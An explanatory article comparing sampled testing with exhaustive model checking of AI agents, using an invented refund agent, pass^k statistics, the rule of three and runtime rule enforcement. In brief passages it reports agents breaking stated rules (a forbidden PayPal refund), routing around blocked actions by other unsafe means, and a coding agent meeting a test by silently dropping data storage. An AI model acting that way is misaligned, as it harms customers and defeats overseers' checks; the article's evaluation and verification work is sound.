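# Exhaustive and sampled coverage in evaluating AI agents' decisions

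## What is the difference between exhaustive and sampled evaluation of an agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to software that can carry out actions. The model produces text, and the software carries out any action requested in that text and returns the result to the model as new input. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers, and some of the agents' actions are hard to undo.

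Sampled evaluation runs an agent a limited number of times and uses the results to estimate how often it takes a particular bad action. Exhaustive evaluation checks whether the action is possible at all in a formal model, which is a finite mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. A computer examines every situation the model allows, and the established technique for this is model checking. The difference between the two methods matters most for failures that are rare and serious. Almost all published testing of agents is sampled.

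### The agent loop and its tree of runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the agent loop. At each step, the model receives a context containing all the earlier messages and generates a response, which may include reasoning, text for the user and a tool call (a request for the software to run a function, such as a database query). The environment returns a result, which is added to the context, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model stops or reaches a limit.

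The software that runs this loop is the harness. It passes inputs to the model, executes the tool calls, and can refuse to execute them. Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. This matters because one rule in the harness can prevent a whole class of failures that the model would otherwise cause.

A run is one complete execution of the agent on a task, and a trace is the record of a run. Two runs from the same starting point often diverge because the model makes a different choice or a tool returns a different reply. Each way of continuing from a point where runs diverge is a branch. All the possible runs from one starting point form a tool-use tree, which forks at every tool call and tool reply, and each run is one path down the tree.

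The number of forks depends on whether one counts them at every tool call or at every token, the word or piece of a word in which language models write. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where pairs of runs on the same programming task first differ by a token. For one model at its usual settings, the median was the fifth token. Most such differences only change the wording, but wording can affect the outcome. In one pair, the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, after which the agent proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run and checking the source code generally in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file and ended with a patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. A tree that forks only at tool calls is far smaller than one that forks at every token, but two runs at the same point in the smaller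 tree may have differently worded histories, which can change the probabilities of what the agent does next.

### A refund agent

An invented customer-service agent is small enough to draw. It has three possible actions: it can look up an order, issue a refund, or send the customer a message and stop. A look-up returns the order's record, including any refund already paid. A refund call can come back in four ways:

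- success
- refusal
- a timeout in which no money moved
- a timeout in which the payment went through but the confirmation never arrived

The model receives the same error message after either timeout. The harness's one relevant rule blocks any further refund on an order after a confirmed success, so it blocks nothing after a timeout, when there is no confirmation. No order may ever be refunded twice. This requirement is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens in any run.

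The root of the tree is a customer's request for a refund on one order. Three branches leave it, one for each action. The message branch ends at once. The look-up branch leads to the order's record and then to another three-way fork. The refund branch splits into four, one for each reply. Below "success", the money has moved once and the harness guards the order against a second refund, so the property holds whatever the model does next. Below "refusal" and "timeout without payment", no money has moved and the model chooses among the three actions again. A second refund call there is harmless if it returns "success". Below "timeout after payment", the model has the same three choices and the same error message as after a timeout without payment, but a second refund call pays the customer again.

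So the shortest failing run has two tool calls, a refund that times out after payment followed by a refund that succeeds. A more natural failing run begins with an order look-up. The model can repeat that look-up indefinitely, so the tree has unlimited depth unless someone limits the number of calls.

Suppose a timeout after payment occurs in 0.5% of runs. When it does, the model retries without checking 20% of the time, and the retry pays out. The rest of the time, it looks up the order, sees the refund and stops, or it writes to the customer. The failure rate is then 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one run in a thousand. Mistakes with money are fairly common. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for rule violations by 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

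### Where the branches come from

When the customer's request is fixed, the refund tree branches only at the model's choices and the tool's replies. Letting the request vary adds a third source of branching.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, shows how a test can treat these sources differently. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them.) A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction. Its messages and the agent's vary from run to run, but the tools that access the shop's database are deterministic, so the same call on the same data always gives the same reply. A refund call in such a test therefore has only one possible reply at any given moment, and repeating the test would never produce the refund agent's timeout.

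Testers can add the missing variation back. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, and separately gave each agent five rewordings of every task. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tool calls failed, but they differed much more in how well they handled the rewordings, even though these did not change the substance of the task. Removing the model's own variation is harder. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests make runs diverge even at a temperature of zero, the setting that in theory makes output repeatable by removing randomness from the model's choice of each token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that zero temperature delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it, and that final scores varied about as much as before.

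Calling an evaluation "exhaustive" therefore means little without stating which of these sources it covers and over what list of possibilities. For example, in *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a program that combines small faults on a customer's phone, such as airplane mode being on, into larger telecom troubleshooting tasks. The program can produce exactly 2,285 tasks, and they tested agents on 114 of them, chosen for a balance of topics and difficulty. At the average cost they give for one model, about 15 cents a task, running all 2,285 would have cost only about $330. That would have covered every task the program can generate, but it would still have sampled the model's choices within each one.

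The same mixture is possible with the refund agent. A tester could force each of the four refund replies in turn and run the model fifty times after each. This covers every listed reply and samples the model's behavior after it. A model checker would more likely take one fixed request and combine all four replies with all three actions available to the model at each decision point, regardless of which actions the model tends to choose.

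Either way, the tester needs to distinguish points in the tree by their state, which is everything about the agent and its environment that can affect what happens next. Barres and colleagues define state as the contents of the databases together with the full log of the interaction. The refund agent's two kinds of timeout leave identical logs but different databases. That difference determines whether a retry is harmless, but it is not visible to the model.

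### Sampled evaluation and its scores

A sampled evaluation needs a set of tasks, a rule for grading a run as a success or a failure, and a number of runs per task. If an agent succeeds in c of its n runs on a task, c/n estimates its chance p of succeeding on that task. The success rate is the average of c/n over all tasks.

Two further scores measure success over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, which for a single task with success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can generate several candidate programs, test them all and keep one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, or p^k. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and isn't helped by the agent's success with someone else. An agent that succeeds nine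 times in ten has a pass@8 of almost 100% but a pass^8 of only 43%, since 0.9^8 = 0.43.

Putting an observed rate into p^k overstates pass^k on average, so Yao and colleagues estimate it by counting. Among all the ways of picking k runs from the n observed, they take the share in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten runs and k = 8, ten successes give an estimate of 1, nine give 9/45 = 0.20, and eight give 1/45, or about 0.02. The estimates are correct on average, but any one of them is very rough, and a single failed run can lower it from 1 to 0.20.

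The order of averaging also matters. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass^k has to be computed for each task before averaging over tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power k generally gives a different result, and the gap can be large. In the 2024 τ-bench results, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others, a difference that the overall success rate doesn't show.

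Milletarì and Kundu also distinguish uncertainty about how an agent does on the tasks tested from uncertainty about how it does on tasks in general. Running each task more times gives a more precise estimate for those tasks, but no information about tasks left out of the evaluation. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent evidence about tasks in general gave a standard error of 0.025. The correct calculation gave 0.073.

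Scores like these were built to measure ability, and they look reassuring when used to measure a rare accident. If success means not issuing a double refund, the refund agent has a pass^8 of 0.999^8, or 99.2%, but it would still refund about ten customers twice over ten thousand runs.

### How many runs agent benchmarks use

Evaluations usually run an agent between one and five times per task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run as standard practice across research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, also calls it common. Relying on one run is risky because results can vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model attempted the same personnel-complaint workflow three times, scoring zero in one run and finishing the first stage before stalling in another.

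The recent protocols reviewed here use one to five runs per task. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model once on each of 77 tasks, for a total of 1,771 runs. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) used one run per task on four benchmarks and three on a fifth, while *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used one, two or three depending on the benchmark. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) used three, as did the two evaluations for which *Maco-RL* (2026) gives a count. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, and Rabanser and colleagues ran theirs five times. The official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, also requires five runs, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide,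 gives three to five as common practice where the environment is random.

Some studies use more runs per task, mostly when they are examining repetition itself. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) used 16 runs per task for its main comparisons. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used up to 64, but reduced that to eight for one expensive agent.

A few runs over hundreds of tasks may be enough to rank agents by average ability, though less often than people assume. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations ten times each over 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

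These numbers of runs are far too small for a one-in-a-thousand event. Five runs of the refund agent would miss the double refund 99.5% of the time, and 64 runs would miss it about 94% of the time. Even these rates assume that payments can time out in the test environment. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticizes earlier tool-use benchmarks for mostly running under idealized conditions, with no injected faults.

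The way an evaluation handles interrupted runs can also remove branches. *EverydayBench* discards any run interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure, and repeats the task until one run finishes cleanly. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* counts such runs as wrong answers. Discarding them is reasonable if the aim is to grade finished work, but it would be a bad choice for anyone worried about what an agent does when something breaks.

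### What each result establishes

Let B be the set of all runs in the tree that refund an order twice. An exhaustive check determines whether B is empty. A sampled evaluation estimates the probability of B, which is the sum of the probabilities of its runs. For the refund agent, B is not empty and its probability is 0.001, so a completed exhaustive check finds the fault, while a sample of ordinary size will very likely contain no run from B.

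A model checker that finds a member of B returns it as a counterexample: refund, timeout after payment, refund, success. The checker doesn't need probabilities to do this and doesn't produce them by itself, so its output would be the same if the model retried blindly only once in a million timeouts. A developer deciding which fault to fix first will still want to know how often each fault occurs.

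Suppose the developer extends the harness's block, so that after a timeout it refuses any further refund on that order. B is now empty, and the check can establish that no run of the formal model fails. Because the check allowed the model any action at every fork, the result does not depend on the 20% figure. It would survive a new language model that retried every time, as long as the harness and the tools stayed the same. (The change has a price. A customer whose first refund timed out without payment now gets nothing until a person steps in, and the safety property is silent about that.)

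An exhaustive check covers only the formal model, which may omit things the real agent encounters. If the description of the original harness listed only three replies to a refund call and left out a timeout after a payment, the check would correctly pass for that model, but the real agent would still pay one customer in a thousand twice. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that verification of agents may rely on inaccurate formal models, and they consider writing specifications the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

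A sample with no failures supports a weaker claim about the real program, that failures under the test conditions are probably rarer than some rate that depends on the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu note that a perfect record does not establish a success probability of one, even though the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. The test conditions can also omit the same thing the formal model omitted. For example, if the simulated payment system times out only when no money has moved, a retry completes the customer's refund and the grader marks it as a success, even though the habit of retrying causes the double payment in real use.

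## How does model checking cover every branch, and what can it prove about an agent?

Model checking can cover a tree of unlimited depth because it examines states instead of runs. Two runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so a program needs to examine that state only once. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson invented the method in the United States in the early 1980s, and Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille invented it independently in France around the same time. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for it.

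### The search

A model checker works on a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, one or more initial states, and a set of transitions. Each transition is a single step the system can take from one state to another. Several transitions can leave the same state, one for each action the language model might choose and each reply a tool might give. A state is reachable if some chain of transitions leads to it from an initial state. The simplest kind of safety property defines some states as bad and holds if none of them is reachable.

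The search goes as follows:

1. Put the initial states in a queue and in a set of visited states.
2. Take the first state out of the queue. If it is bad, stop and report a failure.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one transition can lead to. Add each one that is not yet in the visited set to that set and to the back of the queue, with a note of the state and action it came from.
4. Return to step 2. If the queue is empty, stop and report that the property holds.

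To build the counterexample, the checker follows the notes from the bad state back to an initial state, then prints the path in forward order. The checker takes states from the queue in order of their distance from the start, so no failing run is shorter than the one printed.

An empty queue proves that no bad state is reachable. If one were, step 3 would have added each state on the path to it in turn, until the bad state came up in step 2. The search always ends because the number of states is finite and each enters the queue at most once. An agent that looks up the same order forever keeps returning to a state in the visited set, so its endless branch adds nothing to the queue.

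The same method works for rules about the order of events. To check that no refund comes before a look-up, an engineer adds a flag to the state to record whether a look-up has happened, and counts any refund made before the flag is set as bad. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program then translates each rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state tracks a run's progress with respect to the rule. The checker searches over pairs of system and automaton states.

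### Searching the refund agent

The first step is to decide what a state of the refund agent should contain. It can leave out the message log if the formal model lets the language model take any of its three actions at every point. The language model's actual choices depend on the log, but the formal model allows the same actions whatever the log contains. This is a simple case of state abstraction. The state then records three things: whether money has moved zero times, once, or at least twice; whether the harness has received a confirmed success; and whether the agent is still running.

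These items have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Two of them are impossible, because a confirmation never arrives without a payment. The other ten are reachable, and the search meets a bad one on its sixth step:

| Step | State examined | New states added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running, unpaid | Running, paid once, confirmed; running, paid once, unconfirmed; stopped, unpaid |
| 2 | Running, paid once, confirmed | Stopped, paid once, confirmed |
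| 3 | Running, paid once, unconfirmed | Running, paid twice, confirmed; running, paid twice, unconfirmed; stopped, paid once, unconfirmed |
| 4 | Stopped, unpaid | None |
| 5 | Stopped, paid once, confirmed | None |
| 6 | Running, paid twice, confirmed | None: this state is bad, so the search stops |

In the first step, a look-up, a refusal and a timeout without payment all return to the same state, so they add no new states. Reading the notes back from step 6 gives the counterexample, in which one refund times out after payment and then another succeeds.

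This run has no look-ups because they change nothing in the formal model. A shop's harness might well require a look-up before the first refund. The state would then need a fourth item, and the number of reachable states would rise from ten to twelve. The shortest counterexample would also be more natural, with a look-up, a refund that times out after payment, and then a second refund.

Now suppose the developer makes the harness check the payment system before any retry and block the retry if the order has already been refunded. Running the search again without the look-up rule reaches six states: unpaid, paid once with confirmation, and paid once without confirmation, each either running or stopped. None of these states is bad and the queue empties, so no order gets two refunds, whatever the language model does. This harness still lets the agent retry when no money has moved, unlike one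 that blocks every refund after a timeout.

The proof's only assumption about the language model is that its refund calls pass through the harness. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same assumption explicit. It leaves the language model's internal state out of the formal model and requires only that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. The proof would not cover an agent that could also reach the payment system another way, for example by writing and running its own program.

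### State explosion and its remedies

Six states are easy to search, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of separate things each state describes. If the repaired agent handles n orders in one session, each order is in one of three conditions and the agent is either running or stopped, which makes 2 × 3^n states. Ten orders give 118,098 states and twenty give about 7 billion. At a million states per second, twenty orders would take about two hours to search and thirty would take 13 years. Including a refund amount from one cent to $100 can also multiply the number of states by 10,000. This growth is called state explosion, and much of the research on model checking aims to contain it.

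The visited set is already one remedy, since it merges equal states. With the repaired harness and a single order, the about 10.5 billion different histories of exactly twenty tool calls and replies all end in one of three running states.

Partial-order reduction removes duplicate orderings. If ten agents are each about to look up a different order, the look-ups can happen in 3,628,800 sequences, which together pass through 1,024 different states. Every sequence ends in the same state. When the steps do not affect one another or the property being checked, the checker can follow a single sequence, which passes through only 11 states.

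Symmetry reduction applies when parts of the system are interchangeable. The harness treats all orders alike, so the checker can record how many orders are in each condition and ignore which ones they are. Thirty orders then need 992 states in place of 412 trillion. (In this example one could do better still. The orders do not interact, so a proof for one order is a proof for all of them.)

Bounded model checking avoids listing states at all. It writes the question "can a run fail within k steps?" as one logical formula:

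Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here Init is true when the first state is an initial one, T when each state leads to the next by a transition, and Bad when a state is bad. The signs ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". A program called a solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. Any such values give a counterexample. If there are none, no run of k steps or fewer fails, but a longer one may.

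The bounded result becomes a full proof once every reachable state lies within k steps of the start. For the repaired refund agent, k = 2 is enough. The k needed for a large system is usually unknown in advance, but a limit in the harness can provide a bound instead. If the harness ends every run after 30 tool calls, a run has at most 31 steps, counting the closing message, so a check with k = 31 covers every run.

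Induction can also prove a property, without a search, by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it. In the refund agent, an order begins with no payments, the repaired harness sends a refund only when there has been none, and one refund call pays at most once. An order therefore receives at most one refund payment, however many steps the agent takes.

### Computing the probability of failure

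The search reports that a failure is possible, without saying how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and computes the chance of ever reaching a bad state. If the formal model is a Markov chain, in which fixed probabilities govern every move, the chance x(s) of failing from a state s satisfies

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. Bad states have x = 1, and states from which no bad state is reachable have x = 0. Solving these equations together gives the answer for every state. For the original refund agent, the chance of failing after an unconfirmed payment is 0.2, the language model's rate of blind retries. That leads to the same overall failure rate as before, one run in a thousand.

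The figure of 0.2 has to come from observing the language model. A Markov decision process is a formal model that doesn't need this figure, because it assigns probabilities to the tool replies but leaves the choice of action open. The checker computes the highest and lowest probability of failure over every possible way of choosing actions.

Suppose a refund call succeeds with probability 0.975, is refused with probability 0.015, and ends in each kind of timeout with probability 0.005. The lowest chance of failure is zero, since the language model might never issue a refund. The worst language model keeps calling for refunds until money has moved twice or the harness blocks it. Its chance of failure satisfies x = 0.005 + 0.02x, because a timeout after payment makes failure certain, while a refusal or a timeout without payment leaves the chance of failure unchanged. So x is about 0.0051. With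 the original harness, no language model could have more than about a 1 in 196 chance of causing a double refund on a given order, provided these probabilities are right and stay the same from call to call.

Probabilistic checkers can also check the decisions of a particular language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that queries the model for an action in each state and builds only the part of the decision process that those actions reach.

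### A bug 35 steps deep

The best-known industrial results come from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by engineers there, describes their use of TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and its model checker. By then the engineers had applied TLA+ to ten large systems.

One of these was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. The engineer who designed its copying and recovery mechanisms had tested the code with simulated message loss, duplication and reordering, and stress-tested it for long periods on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which caught several early bugs. He then took a couple of weeks to learn TLA+ and specify the design, and ran the model checker on ten machines.

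The model checker found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing, could lose data. The shortest failing run had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Even if each of the 35 steps had offered only two possibilities, a test choosing at random would have followed that path about once in 34 billion attempts.

The engineers checked a design, on an instance of limited size that they judged large enough to give high confidence. The check could not detect mistakes made in turning that design into the code customers use.

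### Checking agent workflows in advance

Many developers lay out an agent as a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from programs written in four popular agent frameworks, then searches over pairs of a graph node and a rule state. To check approvals, the program deletes every human-approval node and searches from the start of the graph. If a sensitive tool is still reachable, some path leads to it without approval, and the program returns that path.

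They tried this with 15 temporal rules on 18 small workflows of their own, some with deliberate defects. The exhaustive search found all the structural defects they had planted, in five of the workflows. For comparison, they generated ten random traces per workflow. For the two most common kinds of rule, the exhaustive search found every violation that appeared in the traces, plus a missing human review that the traces happened not to reach. The largest search over pairs covered only 24 of them, so state explosion is evidently not a problem for graphs this small. But the benchmark is too artificial to show how common such defects are in practice.

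A workflow graph is a coarse formal model. The refund agent's graph would have one node for the language model, connected to all its tools, and no record of whether money had moved. A rule against calling the refund tool twice would flag the double payment, but it would also flag a harmless retry after a refusal. Distinguishing the two requires a formal model that includes what the tools do.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the proof language Lean to prove that earlier steps in a workflow establish everything a later step needs. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which it should establish. The method can catch a step that relies on evidence from an earlier conversation that the language model will not be shown.

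The proof assumes that the language model does each step correctly whenever the step's preconditions hold. This assumption is useful for checking whether a plan could work at all. A safety result should hold even if the model chooses badly, so it calls for almost the opposite assumption, that the model may take any action.

On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested three workflows that had passed the check and three that had failed it, using five language models. The passing workflows scored 14.80 percentage points higher on hard programming problems and 9.07 points higher on questions about AI papers. With so few workflows, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the proven property, since passing workflows may also be better written in other ways.

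### Checking one trace as it happens

Checking a single trace takes far less work than checking all possible runs. The time grows with the length of the trace and the size of the rule, and there is no state explosion. But a trace that obeys the rule is evidence only about that run.

Published work does not always distinguish checking every possible run from checking recorded ones. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine of about 120 states, and defines the problem as checking whether all possible runs satisfy a set of rules. Its experiments, however, check recorded traces from 15 scenarios. The main method gave the right verdict 86.67% of the time, which measures how well it judges completed runs and doesn't establish that an agent can't produce a bad one.

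Trace checking is much more powerful when the harness does it before each tool call. If the harness stops every call that would break a rule, every run obeys the rule, even though nobody has explored the runs in advance. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Agent-C. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another.

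Rules can refer to earlier calls and to the current contents of databases. One example rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. When this rule was not enforced, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, although its instructions forbade it.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rules and the system allows another tool call, the extended trace can still satisfy the rules. They tested the system on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, and on 34 extra tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of retail tasks with no rule broken rose from 93% to 100% for ordinary tasks and from 24% to 100% for forbidden requests. Task completion also improved slightly, from 76.5% to 80.5% on ordinary retail tasks. However, with one open-weight model,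 an average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

Some rules cannot be enforced this way. "Every search must eventually be followed by a citation" is never definitely broken while a run continues, because the citation might still come. This rule is a liveness property, which means it requires something good to happen eventually. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore enforces only rules that an unfinished trace can definitely break during a run, and leaves liveness rules until the run is over. In Agent-C, an agent that stops before meeting such a requirement ends in an error state, which the guarantee of a compliant run does not cover.

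How firmly the harness blocks also matters. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's settings, the harness blocks a violating call with a warning but allows the same call if the agent repeats it. This improved compliance for five of seven language models. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, went from 0.79 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means it followed every rule. The other two, both strong models, got slightly worse. Such a harness can improve an agent's average behavior, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case, because the refund agent could still make its second payment by trying again.

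Enforcing a rule and checking a harness in advance complement each other. The repaired refund harness enforces a rule that the payment record must be consulted before each retry. Enforcement guarantees that the agent obeys this rule, but determining whether the rule is enough to prevent a double payment requires a search over the payment system's possible replies.

### Missing behaviors and wrong properties

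The six-state proof assumes that the payment system gives a true and final answer about whether money has moved. The failure returns if the formal model allows a payment to wait in a queue after a timeout and go through later. In that case, a refund times out with its payment pending, the status check finds no payment, the retry succeeds, and then the pending payment also goes through. The earlier search could not have found this run because its formal model had no pending payments. The usual fix is to send both requests with the same identifier, so that the payment system treats the second as a repeat of the first. Agent-C has a similar weakness, since Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data.

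The property can be wrong too. A developer might write "the log never shows two successful refunds" and find that the original, faulty harness passes, because a timeout followed by a success leaves only one success in the log even though the customer was refunded twice. A property can also forbid correct behavior. For example, a customer who returns two items from one order a week apart may be owed two refunds.

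Such mistakes are easy to make in a formal language. One of the rules that Xavier and colleagues test requires a deployment to lead to an approval. As they define it, a workflow breaks the rule only if it deploys a second time before getting approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval would pass.

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, gives two useful terms for these problems, from the computer scientist Ion Stoica and his colleagues. A requirement gap exists when the written requirements leave out or misstate something that people want, and a model gap exists when testing assumes conditions that differ from those in real use. Stoica's example is a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster by no longer storing the data. The written requirements did not include storing users' data, which is a requirement gap. The test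 requests also followed a predictable pattern, unlike real data, so the program could calculate the expected answers, which is a model gap.

As the example shows, ordinary tests also have both gaps, so the gaps are not a reason to prefer sampling. A formal model at least puts its assumptions where a reviewer can read them. The list of four refund replies is short enough for someone who knows the payment system to notice that a pending payment is missing. In a simulated payment system, the same omission could go unnoticed in thousands of lines of code.

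Engineers can also look for the model gap directly. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe PObserve, a tool Amazon built in 2023. It takes logs from a real system, in testing or in production, and checks whether the formal specification allows what happened. A log in which a payment appeared after the status check had found none would fail, and the developer would learn that the formal model was missing a possible reply. This only works for behaviors that have already occurred, so a rare one could still do damage before anyone knew about it.

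Error replies deserve the most care. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures it examined in distributed systems. A timeout is a non-fatal error. Retries can also cause problems that the refund property doesn't cover. If thousands of agents retry at once when the payment system slows down, they add to its load and may keep it from recovering. Amazon's engineers mostly study this kind of collapse by simulation, because it is hard to define as a bad state that the system must never enter.

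### Task success and unrealistic counterexamples

A harness that blocked every refund would satisfy the refund agent's safety property. A liveness property would rule this out by requiring that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one. But this property fails when the language model is unconstrained, because the formal model allows an agent that looks up orders forever or sends a message and stops. Proving that the agent finishes its work requires an assumption about the language model's choices, and Wang and colleagues make one.

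The evidence conflicts on whether safety rules make agents less useful in practice. Dantas and colleagues call the loss seen in one τ-bench study a "verifier tax". In that study, enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they turned to other unsafe routes. Kamath and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that task completion rose. The difference may come from how thoroughly the rules covered the shop's policy and from what happened after a refusal, since Kamath and colleagues' system then looks for a permitted call.

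*MENTOR* (2026) gives more guidance after a refusal. It builds a graph from a written manual once, in advance, and marks at each point which calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion. When it blocks a call at run time, it suggests a step that has to come first or corrects the call's arguments. A language model still interprets the task and some of the tool outputs, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

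Elkoussy and Perez point out that blocking an agent halfway through a transaction can do harm by leaving its records inconsistent. A formal model can include this danger if the developer counts "stopped with the transaction half done" as a bad state.

Another drawback of leaving the language model unconstrained is that the search can find counterexamples that no real model would produce. In the original refund agent, the search also finds a double payment in which the refund call times out after the payment goes through, the agent looks up the order and sees the refund in the record, and it then issues the refund again. A good language model may never do that. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with workflow graphs, where the search follows paths that the real agent might never take, and they have not measured how often this causes false alarms.

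False alarms matter less when the fix does no harm. A second full refund on an order is never legitimate, so blocking it is harmless even if the language model would never have requested it. The block also works if a customer finds wording that makes the model request one. Blocking an action that is sometimes right, such as a second partial refund, is harder to justify. In that case, a tester can replay the counterexample with the real language model, forcing the same tool replies and running the model many times from the point where it would have to make the bad choice.

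## What does a sampled evaluation show when no failure appears?

A sampled evaluation in which nothing goes wrong puts an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. More runs lower this limit but cannot bring it to zero.

### The probability of a clean record

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability

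(1 − p)^n

The refund agent pays a customer twice in one run in a thousand. The chance that 300 runs include no double payment is 0.999^300, or 74%. Cutting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 runs, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is 2,994.2 (ln is the natural logarithm).

A tester doesn't know p and has to reason backwards from the record. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

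After 300 runs without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Whatever an agent's true rate, there is at most a 5% chance that its runs come out clean and the tester reports a bound below that rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

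Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the refund agent produces this record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

Five runs per task is generous by the standards of current agent benchmarks, but an agent that passes all five could still be failing at that task almost half the time.

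The refund agent's fault can appear only when a timeout follows payment, which happens in 0.5% of runs. In 300 runs, a tester can expect one or two such timeouts and has a 22% chance of seeing none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made tools fail at random at set rates, and at the three lowest rates its first analysis found no tool failures in any of 90 groups of trials. With 50 trials per group and rates of 0.1% or less, only about 2.4 failures were expected in all 4,500 trials. The models had encountered no failures; they had not changed their behavior at low failure rates. A tester of the refund agent should report how many runs included a timeout after payment, because runs without one provide no evidence about how the agent handles retries.

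### From one run to many customers

Even a low bound on the failure rate per run can leave a high chance of failure across many customers. After 300 clean runs, the tester cannot rule out a rate of 0.99%. At that rate, the next 300 customers have a 95% chance of including at least one double refund. To keep the chance of any double refund among 10,000 customers to 1%, the rate per run has to be about one in a million, and showing that takes about 3 million clean runs.

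Some industries have much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer relying only on testing would need 3 billion flight hours without such an error to show that it meets this target, which is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

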